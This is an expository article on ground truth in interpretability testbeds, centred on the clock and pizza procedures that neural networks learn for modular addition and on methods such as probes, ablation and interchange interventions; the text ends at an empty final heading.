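# Task-level and mechanism-level ground truth in interpretability testbeds

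## Two things that can be known about a test network

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose constants are called weights. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, which sets the weights automatically, but nobody writes down the steps that the finished network will follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes behavioural study from mechanistic study. Behavioural study examines only pairs of inputs and outputs, while mechanistic study examines the weights and the activations, which are the numbers that units inside the network produce on a given input.

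Some researchers hope that this kind of study will teach them about the world as well as about networks. Knowledge extraction means learning something from a trained network by examining it, instead of using its outputs directly. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, saw an ambitious version called "microscope AI". Researchers would train a network to predict a large body of data and inspect it to find out what it had learned, and people would then act on that knowledge themselves. The post gives the example of Google Translate, which normally provides only a translation, whereas a microscope would give access to the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system. Olah thought that microscopes would probably not compete with AI systems that act for themselves, and he put more weight on other uses of interpretability.

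Anyone who claims to have extracted knowledge from a network this way has to show that the network really contained it, but for an ordinary network there is no known answer to check the claim against. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) argues that this lack of "ground-truth" explanations holds interpretability back. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) adds that it also makes methods for evaluating explanations hard to trust. Testing whether such a method can tell true explanations from false ones requires knowing the true ones, and nobody knows them for the networks people care about. Researchers therefore build testbeds, which are networks or sets of networks in which they have planted a known answer. Hubinger's post describes an early form, the "auditing game". One researcher alters an image classifier, for example so that it labels pictures containing both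 a dog and a cat as rifles. A colleague then has to diagnose the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's errors.

### A function and a procedure

The kind of answer that is known varies from testbed to testbed. Let f be the function that a network computes, g a function that the researchers know, and D a set of inputs. Task-level ground truth is the knowledge that f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. (For trained networks, the equality usually holds for nearly every x.) The definition includes D, and agreement on D does not establish what the network does on other inputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) likewise defines a task by a chosen subset of inputs.

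Mechanism-level ground truth is knowledge of the intermediate quantities a network computes between input and output, where they are held and how each depends on the others. An exact statement of it includes an algorithm, written as a list of variables with a rule for computing each from earlier ones, and a mapping that assigns every variable to a part of the network and translates the activations there into values of the variable. The mapping must also hold under intervention, so that if an experimenter forces a part into the state that stands for some value, the rest of the network behaves as the algorithm would from that value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the formal theory of this relation. In its terms, behaviour alone is a model with two variables, an input that causes an output, and a mechanism fills in the variables between them.

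Two ordinary computer programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to n show the gap. One uses a loop that adds each number to a running total, and the other uses the formula n(n+1)/2. Both print the same answer for every n, but their intermediate values differ. For n = 5, the loop's total goes through 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, while the formula program computes 6 (n + 1), then 30, then 15.

Both programs hold a 6 in memory at some point. Suppose someone pauses each program there and changes the 6 to a 7. The loop still has 4 and 5 to add, so it prints 16. The formula program multiplies 7 by 5, halves the result and prints 17.5. This edit distinguishes the two programs. Comparing their unedited outputs would not, whatever the inputs, and neither would finding a 6 in memory on this one input.

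Sun and Toneva built neural networks that use different procedures for the same task, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six procedures, four that sort the list first and two that use counting to catch duplicates, and generated 100 network variants of each. All 600 networks reach at least 96% accuracy, so accuracy can't be used to tell which procedure a network follows. Their activations, however, do differ by procedure. On a similarity score that approaches 1 when activations cannot distinguish two procedures, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting ones. Networks trained in the ordinary way can also differ in procedure. Those that learn modular addition, for example, may follow procedures that researchers have nicknamed the clock and the pizza.

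In a common middle case, researchers know which variables a network keeps track of but not how it computes them or what it does with them. For the loop program, that would mean knowing that memory holds a running total, but not which instruction updates it or whether the printed answer depends on it. The formula program could also keep a running total, updating it at every step but never using it.

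### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models and many testbeds are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or, in a toy task, single digits. The embedding is a lookup table that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position.

The residual stream works as shared memory. Every later component reads from it and adds its output to it. If h is the stream entering a layer, the layer computes h′ = h + Attn(h) and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). (These formulas omit a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Attn is attention, which moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes a weight for each of the others and brings in a weighted average of what it reads there. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, treats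 each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability. Every component adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the outputs added so far. Barez and colleagues explain that this lets researchers examine each component's contribution separately.

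### Reading, removing and swapping activations

The least invasive way to examine a network's internals is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. When a probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it, as with the unused running total. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no causal role.

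In ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and sees what changes. This can establish whether a network uses a concept, but Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that it does not characterise how the network uses it.

Researchers ablate many components to try to narrow a network down to a circuit, the subset of components and connections said to carry out a given task. They often score circuits by faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's outputs when everything outside it is ablated. But ablating the rest of the network also changes the conditions in which the circuit's components work. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. They compared pairs of candidate circuits from four automatic search methods. In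 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the candidate with the worse behaviour scored higher on a standard faithfulness measure. Faithfulness is therefore decent evidence about where a computation happens, but weaker evidence that the circuit is the right one.

An interchange intervention tests a more specific hypothesis, that certain activations carry a particular variable of a proposed algorithm. The experimenter runs the network on a base input while replacing those activations with the ones from a source input. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts.

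Geiger and colleagues explain this in their 2021 paper with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network follows a two-step program, which computes s = x + y and then outputs s + z. Suppose location L in the network is thought to hold s. The base input (1, 2, 3) normally gives 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), s is 9. If the source's activation at L is copied into the base run, the program predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12.

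One correct prediction proves little, though. Another network could compute y + z at L, add x afterwards, and also get every sum right. In the same swap, L supplies 5 + 6 = 11, and the network adds the base's x, which is 1, to get 12 again. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the program still predicts 12, but this network outputs 13.

Researchers therefore try many swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the hypothesised algorithm's prediction. A network that computes x + y at L, and uses it as the program does, has an IIA of 100%. For the same hypothesis, the network that computes y + z there has an IIA of 6.7% over all pairs of digit triples, because its output matches the prediction only when x and z change by the same amount from base to source. Both networks have perfect accuracy on the task.

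Ordinary accuracy is the special case of IIA in which the base and the source are always the same input. The swap then changes nothing, so IIA tests only the function.

A low IIA is evidence against a particular pairing of algorithm and location. The algorithm may still be right, because the network might store x + y elsewhere or spread it over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the method to spread-out variables by rotating the activation space before the swap, so that the experimenter can swap values along directions that span many units.

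### Three ways of planting

Planting means putting a known function or mechanism into a network. Researchers can do this by choosing the training data, constraining training, or setting the weights directly. Which method is suitable depends on the kind of extraction claim they want to test.

Researchers usually teach a language model a known rule through its training data. They write examples that follow the rule and train the model until its outputs follow it too. *Pando* (2026), for instance, uses randomly drawn decision trees over ten named fields as the rules. This method provides task-level ground truth, but the training process determines the mechanism that implements the rule.

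The results of interpretability tools depend heavily on how the model was trained. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in small language models, including false beliefs about baking cakes. They used seven training methods, tuned so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools for reading the quirk from the activations still did far better on some of these models than on others. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reran some of these audits on 19 such models. The logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network into logits as if they came from the last layer, did better on models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test (a correlation of 0.76). Training seems to have damaged those models less.

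Neither result shows that the variants follow different procedures, because some recipes may just leave a stronger trace of the quirk in the activations. Either way, this is a problem for someone testing a tool, since variants matched on behaviour still differed in the information available to the tool.

A training constraint can plant the mechanism as well. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, in which researchers decide in advance which part of the network should hold each variable of an algorithm. During training, they replace a variable's value in the algorithm with the value it takes on another input, make the matching swap in the network, and adjust the weights to reduce any difference between the two outputs. If the outputs match on every swap, the mapping between variables and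 network parts holds under intervention.

Their smallest example is a network for logical AND, with one hidden unit assigned to each of its two inputs. At the start it answers all four inputs correctly, but 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong output, for an IIA of 81.25%, because each hidden unit also carries a little of the input assigned to the other. A single training update raises IIA to 100% without changing the four answers. In larger networks, the constraint still allows parts with no assigned variable to influence the output. Gupta and colleagues use a stricter version that also swaps activations in those parts and penalises any effect.

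A network's weights can also be set directly, without training. Lindner and colleagues automated this with Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformers, but a small network's weights can be set by hand. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues do this for a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The weights place each result in its own set of four known units, and a computer check of the swaps confirms this mapping.

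The mechanism here is known as completely as it can be, but a method that succeeds on such a tidy network may still fail on a trained one. For example, after the same small network undergoes ordinary training on the shapes task, inspecting its weights does not reveal whether it follows that algorithm, and the two verdicts can be identified only after a learned rotation of its activations.

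## Two procedures for adding on a circle

Modular addition is addition on numbers that wrap around at a fixed number p, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock p is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2. A network for this task receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output c = (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

The task is attractive partly because researchers can test a network on every possible input. With p = 59, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 inputs, and task-level ground truth covers all of them. If a network gets them all right, the only remaining question is how it computes the answers.

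Each number enters the network as a separate token, and its embedding starts out random. Nothing in the input marks 7 as the neighbour of 8, so any such order has to come from training.

### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. To explain it, Nanda and colleagues used the trained network's weights and activations to work out what it computes. They named the procedure Fourier multiplication, but later papers mostly call it the clock.

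The clock turns each number into an angle. It uses a whole number k, the frequency, and sets w = 2πk/p. The embedding places a at (cos wa, sin wa), the point at angle wa on a circle of radius 1. With k = 1 the numbers go round in order, like the hours on a clock face, and with a larger k each step between consecutive numbers covers k times the angle.

The attention and MLP layers then add the two angles. They have only the coordinates of the points to work with, so the addition goes through two trigonometric identities:

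cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output matrices give each candidate answer c the logit

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine is largest at zero, so the c equal to a + b gets the highest logit. The wrapping needs no extra step, because p steps around the circle make k full turns and end where they started.

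On the 12-hour face, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.866), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). For 8 + 6, the identities give (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5 for the cosine and (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866 for the sine. These are the coordinates of 2, at 60°. Adding the angles gives the same point, since 240° + 180° = 420°, or one full turn plus 60°. The answer 2 gets a logit of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

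With a large modulus, one circle barely separates the right answer from the best wrong one. At modulus 113, the right answer scores 1 on a single circle and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. Trained networks therefore use several circles of different frequencies and add up their logits. Each circle's logits form a wave that peaks at the correct answer, and the waves mostly differ elsewhere. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five circles, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

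A weighted sum of these five waves explains 95% of the variance in the logits over all inputs and candidate answers. The ablations are stronger evidence, because they test whether the network depends on the waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions markedly worse, while removing all the other frequencies cut the loss (the penalty that training minimises) by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also ablated the MLP activations, where ten directions carry the sine and cosine of w(a + b) for the five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and deleting only them made the network do worse than uniform guessing.

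*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this account described what enters and leaves the MLP layer but not how the layer computes its output from its input.

Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the same network's internals were moving from memorised answers to the circle computation, while its performance on the training pairs stayed flat. Someone watching only its answers to those pairs would have missed the change.

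### The pizza

The identities for adding angles require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because its weights and the content they multiply can both depend on the input. If the attention weights are fixed, attention cannot multiply the two quantities in this way.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network on modulus 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Their Model B is an ordinary one-layer transformer. In Model A, they set every attention weight to the same constant, so the attention layer could only add the two embeddings. Model A also reached 100% accuracy, and its embeddings also lay on circles, but it followed a different procedure, which they named the pizza.

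The pizza starts from the same two points on the circle and takes their average, which is the midpoint between them. The standard formulas for sums of cosines and sines give its coordinates:

(cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin wa + sin wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

Both coordinates of the midpoint contain the factor r = cos(w(a − b)/2). The midpoint therefore lies at distance |r| from the centre, on a line through the centre at angle θ = w(a + b)/2, which is half the angle that the clock computes. The clock uses points on the circle, while the pizza uses midpoints inside it, where pairs with the same sum fall into the same two opposite slices.

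The slices come in pairs because halving an angle on a circle gives two possible answers. On a clock face, 1 + 1 and 8 + 6 both make 2, but the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30° and the midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°. Doubling removes the ambiguity, since twice 30° is 60° and twice 210° is 420°, which is the same angle as 60°.

The network can do the doubling with absolute values. Write the midpoint as (x, y) = (r cos θ, r sin θ). Then

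|x| − |y| = |r| · (|cos θ| − |sin θ|) ≈ |r| · cos 2θ.

The approximation is exact at every multiple of 45°, and |cos θ| − |sin θ| is always within 0.17 of cos 2θ. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives approximately |r| sin 2θ. An MLP whose units set negative numbers to zero can compute an absolute value with two units, because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

Since 2θ = w(a + b), the network now holds the clock's point multiplied by |r|. The output matrices do the same job as before, and the logit for c is

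|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the length of the midpoint. It is near 1 when the two numbers are close together on the circle, because their midpoint is near the rim. When they are far apart, the midpoint is near the centre and all the logits shrink. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric weighted sum of the four coordinates contains cos(w(a − b)/2), so a network that begins by adding the embeddings has this factor automatically.

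For 8 + 6, the average of (−0.5, −0.866) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.433). This point lies at 210°, at a distance of 0.866 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. Its logit is 0.866 this time, and its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.75. The recipe with absolute values gives (0.317, 0.612), which lies at about 63° rather than 60°, but the nearest hour is still 2.

Trained networks get a better approximation by using many units. Yip and colleagues worked out how this goes in networks with constant attention. Each MLP unit responds most when the midpoint lies in one particular direction, and it raises the logits of the answers at twice that angle. A midpoint at 210° thus activates the units that face roughly 210°, and these push up answers near 60°. Every unit on its own is a crude guide, but with units facing all ways their sum approximates the integral

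∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full turn. In the network they examined most closely, the sum was within 3% to 5% of the integral. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubling from input to output angle in a two-layer network for modulus 23. They describe the way the units' errors cancel as majority voting.

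### Why opposite pairs fail, and what repairs them

On the clock face, 1 is at 30° and 7 is directly opposite at 210°, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The pairs 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, have the same midpoint, although the three sums are 8, 10 and 0. For all of these pairs, the pizza procedure gives every possible answer a logit of zero, so it cannot pick out the correct sum. The clock procedure still works because it adds the angles. For 1 and 7, 30° + 210° = 240°, which is the position of 8.

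Using more circles helps only when the modulus is suitable. On the 12-hour face, 1 and 7 are again opposite each other on every circle with odd k. On circles with even k they share a point, but so do 2 and 8, so those two answers tie. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not so on another.

Model A's three main circles have k = 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 10, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is 0.03 on the first circle, 0.93 on the second and 0.13 on the third, so the first carries hardly any signal. If the three circles are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 1.09 and the best wrong answer 0.93, so the model's output depends almost entirely on the second circle.

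Zhong and colleagues tested this dependence by rebuilding Model A's embeddings from one circle at a time. With a single circle its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. For three circles they give two figures: 91.4% when they kept the six directions in which the embeddings vary most, and 99.7% when they kept the three main circles. (The two selections presumably differ.)

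They also found a second kind of repair. Each of the three main circles has a companion with double its frequency, on which nearly opposite numbers become near neighbours. On a doubled 12-hour face, 1 and 7 both sit at 60°, and so does their midpoint. The companion scores each answer by how far it lies from that direction on the original face, and the farthest hour from 60° is 8, at 240°. In general its contribution to the logit is

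−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which favours the right answer exactly where the main circle is weakest. When a and b are close together it pushes the wrong way, so it has to carry less weight than the main circle.

The companions hardly mattered in the fully trained Model A, where removing all three lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. In another network, examined early in training, removing one companion lowered accuracy more, from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions form early to compensate for opposite pairs and that training later prunes them.

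### Telling the two apart at modulus 59

Both models give the right answer everywhere, so Zhong and colleagues needed measures that look past the answer. They defined two.

Gradient symmetricity compares the effects of small changes to the two embeddings. For a given a, b and c, one computes the gradient of c's logit with respect to the embedding of a, which is the direction of change that raises the logit fastest, and does the same for b. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random triples. In a pizza, the logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are the same and the cosine is 1. In an ideal clock, the cosine is cos(w(a − b)), which is 0.5 for 8 and 6 on the clock face and averages zero over all pairs.

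Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the correct answer, c = a + b. For that answer, the clock's formula gives a constant and the pizza's gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends only on a − b. To calculate the measure, one groups all input pairs by a − b, averages the standard deviations of the correct logit within the groups, and divides that average by the standard deviation over all pairs. An ideal pizza scores 0 because pairs with the same difference have the same logit. An ideal clock would give zero divided by zero, but in a trained clock the correct logit still varies a little for other reasons. That variation has little to do with a − b, so the measure comes out high.

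| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | constant | ordinary |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the six largest directions of the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |
| Procedure | pizza | clock |

The first sentence of the paper's fourth section reverses the two labels. Model B's gradient symmetricity is far below a pizza's 100% but well above an ideal clock's zero, so Model B is probably not a perfectly clean example of a clock.

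Zhong and colleagues also compared the two formulas with Model A's logits. They isolated each of the three main circles in turn and recomputed the logits for all inputs and candidate answers. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance each time, and the clock formula about 75%.

The clock formula would explain about 75% of the variance for any network that uses the pizza procedure, because the two formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)) and differ only by a multiplier that is never negative. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from the pizza formula and found that the clock formula explained 81% of their variance. The pizza formula explains logits generated from the clock formula equally well. Explaining four fifths of the variance is therefore not enough to identify the procedure, and the pizza formula's closeness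 to 100% is what matters in Zhong and colleagues' comparison.

The result also depends on isolating a circle first. When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits of a whole network with constant attention, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the other formula 86%. They trace this to frequencies at double the main ones, which make the same correction as the companion circles. If the correction has half the weight of the main circle, the multiplier is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| − ½ cos(w(a − b)), which stays between 0.5 and 0.75. The network still averages the embeddings and doubles the angle, but its logits closely resemble a clock's.

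Distance irrelevance should be less affected by this problem. It measures how much of the remaining variation in the correct logit depends on a − b, however small that variation is. Zhong and colleagues treat it as the decisive sign of a pizza, and use gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock.

### Turning attention up and down

Model A and Model B are the two ends of a scale. Zhong and colleagues defined an attention rate α and replaced each head's matrix of attention weights M with

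M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention and at α = 0 constant attention. (Yip and colleagues state this convention backwards.) They then trained many one-layer transformers with α drawn at random between 0 and 1, first at a fixed width of 128 and then at widths from 32 to 512. The width is the length of the vectors in the residual stream. They discarded the runs that did not reach 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, so all the networks they compared had learned the task.

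Networks with circular embeddings were mostly pizzas if their attention rate was low and mostly clocks if it was high. The switch happened at a fairly definite attention rate, which was higher for wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width makes the linear layers more capable but does less for attention, whose weights are single numbers at any width. Some networks fell in between, and Zhong and colleagues think these may use the clock procedure on some circles and the pizza procedure on others.

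Ordinary attention makes a clock likely but does not guarantee one. Several tries at width 1,024 and α = 1 produced a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%, which is a pizza by both measures. In a network with ordinary attention that was tracked through training, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and then faded.

Removing attention doesn't always produce the pizza procedure either. When Zhong and colleagues fed the two embeddings side by side into a network without attention, instead of adding them first, distance irrelevance was generally very high. Sager and colleagues trained a network of this side-by-side type, with modulus 31, using a range of learning rules. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 for every rule that led to generalisation. The procedure a network learns seems to depend on whether it adds the embeddings before its first nonlinear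 step.

The clock and the pizza describe networks whose embeddings form circles, which were a minority of the successful runs. Zhong and colleagues scored circularity by how closely the four largest directions of variation in the embeddings follow single cosine waves, and counted a network as circular at 99.5% or more. Of the successful one-layer runs, 34.31% qualified. With two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. The cut-off is strict and may exclude some nearly circular networks, but other networks had clearly different embeddings, such as points along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues leave open how those networks add, so neither the clock nor the pizza is an established description of most of the successful runs.

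### What was left open in 2023

Zhong and colleagues had complete task-level ground truth, but they could not determine from it which procedure a network followed, or even whether anyone had described that procedure.

To use such networks as ground truth for testing an interpretability method, a researcher has to establish which procedure each network uses, because a change as small as fixing the attention weights can alter it. A researcher who reasonably assumed from the clock result that all networks use the clock for modular addition would have marked a method wrong for correctly reporting that Model A averages its embeddings.

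The two procedures give the same answer but different logits. Model A and Model B therefore compute different functions if all 59 logits count as the network's output, not just the largest. Distance irrelevance relies on this difference, so it can be measured without access to the network's internals. Task-level ground truth usually covers only which logit is largest, and by that standard the models are identical.

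Swapping activations would not automatically distinguish the clock from the pizza either. Suppose the hypothesis is only that the network holds the angle for a + b just before the output matrices. Copying that state from another input makes the network output the other input's sum, both in an ideal clock and, except for opposite pairs, in an ideal pizza. Both would therefore get a high interchange intervention accuracy. The length of the copied vector depends on a − b in the pizza and is constant in the clock, but a swap can test for this difference only if the hypothesis includes the length.

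Other researchers have since disputed that the clock and the pizza are separate procedures. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks of both kinds represent their inputs in equivalent ways.

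## Are the two procedures really one?

The two challenges from 2025 are based on different arguments. McCracken and colleagues accept that networks may add on the circle in different ways, and claim only that these ways share one abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that trained networks hardly ever contain a clock.

### Narrowing down the answer

The abstract algorithm is a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. When a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 12 = 3 × 4, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 determine a number on the 12-hour face. For example, dividing 8 and 6 by 3 leaves 2 and 0, so their sum leaves 2 and must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing them by 4 leaves 0 and 2, so their sum leaves 2 and must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so 8 + 6 is 2 on the face. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers spaced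 a fixed step apart.

Circles can represent these lists. With k = 4, numbers three apart share a point on the face, and with k = 3, numbers four apart do.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use, so McCracken and colleagues relax the idea. An approximate coset is a run of numbers that are neighbours on a given circle. On Model A's circle with k = 17, adding 7 to a number moves it one place round, because 7 × 17 is 119, or two full turns plus one place. If the sum is 30, its two nearest neighbours on either side complete the set 16, 23, 30, 37, 44. On the circle with k = 3 the step is 20, and the set is 49, 10, 30, 50, 11. On the circle with k = 44 the step is 4, and the set is 22, 26, 30, 34, 38. Only 30 is in all three. (A trained network does this softly. Each circle's logits fall off gradually around the right answer, and the network adds them up.)

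The case that networks work this way rests on a model of single MLP units. A unit's preactivation is the weighted sum it computes before its nonlinear step. In a "simple neuron" the preactivation is

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

a wave in a plus a wave in b, both of the same frequency. The phases φ₁ and φ₂ determine which a and which b activate the unit most. Its output weights form a third wave, which peaks at the sum of those two numbers. A unit tuned to a = 10 and b = 20 therefore raises the logit of 30 most, and those of 30's neighbours on its circle slightly less.

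McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many circles a network needs. A wrong answer scores close to the right one only if it lies near it on every circle. Each extra random circle eliminates a roughly constant fraction of these close answers, so the number of circles needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus n. By their estimate, ln n circles give an even chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than 15% of its own score. That is about 4.1 circles for modulus 59 and 4.7 for modulus 113, and the modulus-113 network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had five. In trained networks with moduli up to several thousand, the number of circles closely follows a logarithmic curve.

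They tested the simple-neuron model by replacing the preactivations of trained transformers with fitted waves. They trained ten networks for each combination of two training settings, and in a large share of the combinations all ten still got every answer right after this replacement. At the composite modulus 66, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, though many learned only one such frequency along with others that do not give exact cosets. They also propose that the lines and looping curves Zhong and colleagues found in place of circular embeddings appear when the plotted directions belong to circles of different frequencies. Many of the unclassified networks may therefore also use circles to add.

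The exact shape of the waves is less universal. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained MLPs without a shared embedding to add modulo 97. The networks' input weights formed nearly square waves, which jump between two values. A square wave still picks out a run of neighbours on a circle, so these networks fit the idea of approximate cosets but not the formula for a simple neuron. When Swaroop replaced the trained weights with ideal waves, cosine input weights gave 99.96% accuracy and square ones 99.92%. A replacement test that measures only accuracy can evidently pass with the wrong waveform, which also weakens the test on transformers.

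The abstract algorithm also does not specify how a network gets from a and b to the approximate cosets of their sum, and the clock and the pizza differ in this step. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing the algorithm to a textbook search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. They allow that "very different pizza or clock circuits" may compute the same features.

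### A disc or a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examine that missing step. They take all the units of one frequency and ask what shape their preactivations make over all input pairs. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the same angle φ in each unit, the preactivation expands to

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. The units all depend on these two numbers and differ only in how they weight them, so the group encodes only the midpoint, and the points fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the expansion needs four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which give the two positions separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

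Adding the first number to the third and the second to the fourth turns the torus into the disc. The disc is in this sense a projection of the torus. The projection loses information, because opposite pairs on the clock face are different points on the torus but all share one midpoint.

The theorem shows that the clock's point (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)) cannot appear if the units are simple neurons and φ₁ and φ₂ have the same distribution and spread over a continuous range. This follows almost immediately from the first assumption, because a wave in a plus a wave in b contains no product of the two, and the clock needs products. The theorem is therefore evidence against the clock only if trained units are simple neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude from their measurements that they are, and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

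Trained phases are never exactly equal either, so the choice between disc and torus is a matter of degree. If a unit's two phases differ by 11°, about 1% of its variance falls outside the disc.

For their first test, they downloaded the original Model A and Model B and looked at one frequency in each. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. An MLP that adds the two embeddings gave the same result. In an MLP that receives the embeddings side by side, four directions each accounted for about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

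The larger test used 703 networks of each of these four types. (The main text could be read as meaning 703 in total, but the appendices give the number per type.) For every unit, they recorded the input pair that activates it most and the centre of its activity over all pairs. Both lie where a = b if the unit's phases are equal. They then compared the types by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero when the two are identical.

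| Types compared | Distance, strongest input | Distance, centre of activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and adding MLP | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Ordinary attention and adding MLP | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side MLP | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Ordinary attention and side-by-side MLP | 0.172 | 0.195 |

A figure caption in the same paper gives 0.024 and 0.018 for the first row. With either set of numbers, the two attention types are much closer to each other than to the MLPs, though the difference between them is statistically significant. The comparison covers only the alignment of each unit's phases, so it can't rule out other differences.

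Part of the dispute is about where the angles get added. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take the clock to compute the sum of the angles before the MLP. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) describes attention and the MLP as jointly adding the angles. Nanda and colleagues found the sum in the MLP's activations, which come after the nonlinear step. A disc before that step contradicts the first version of the clock but not necessarily the second.

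### What remains of the difference

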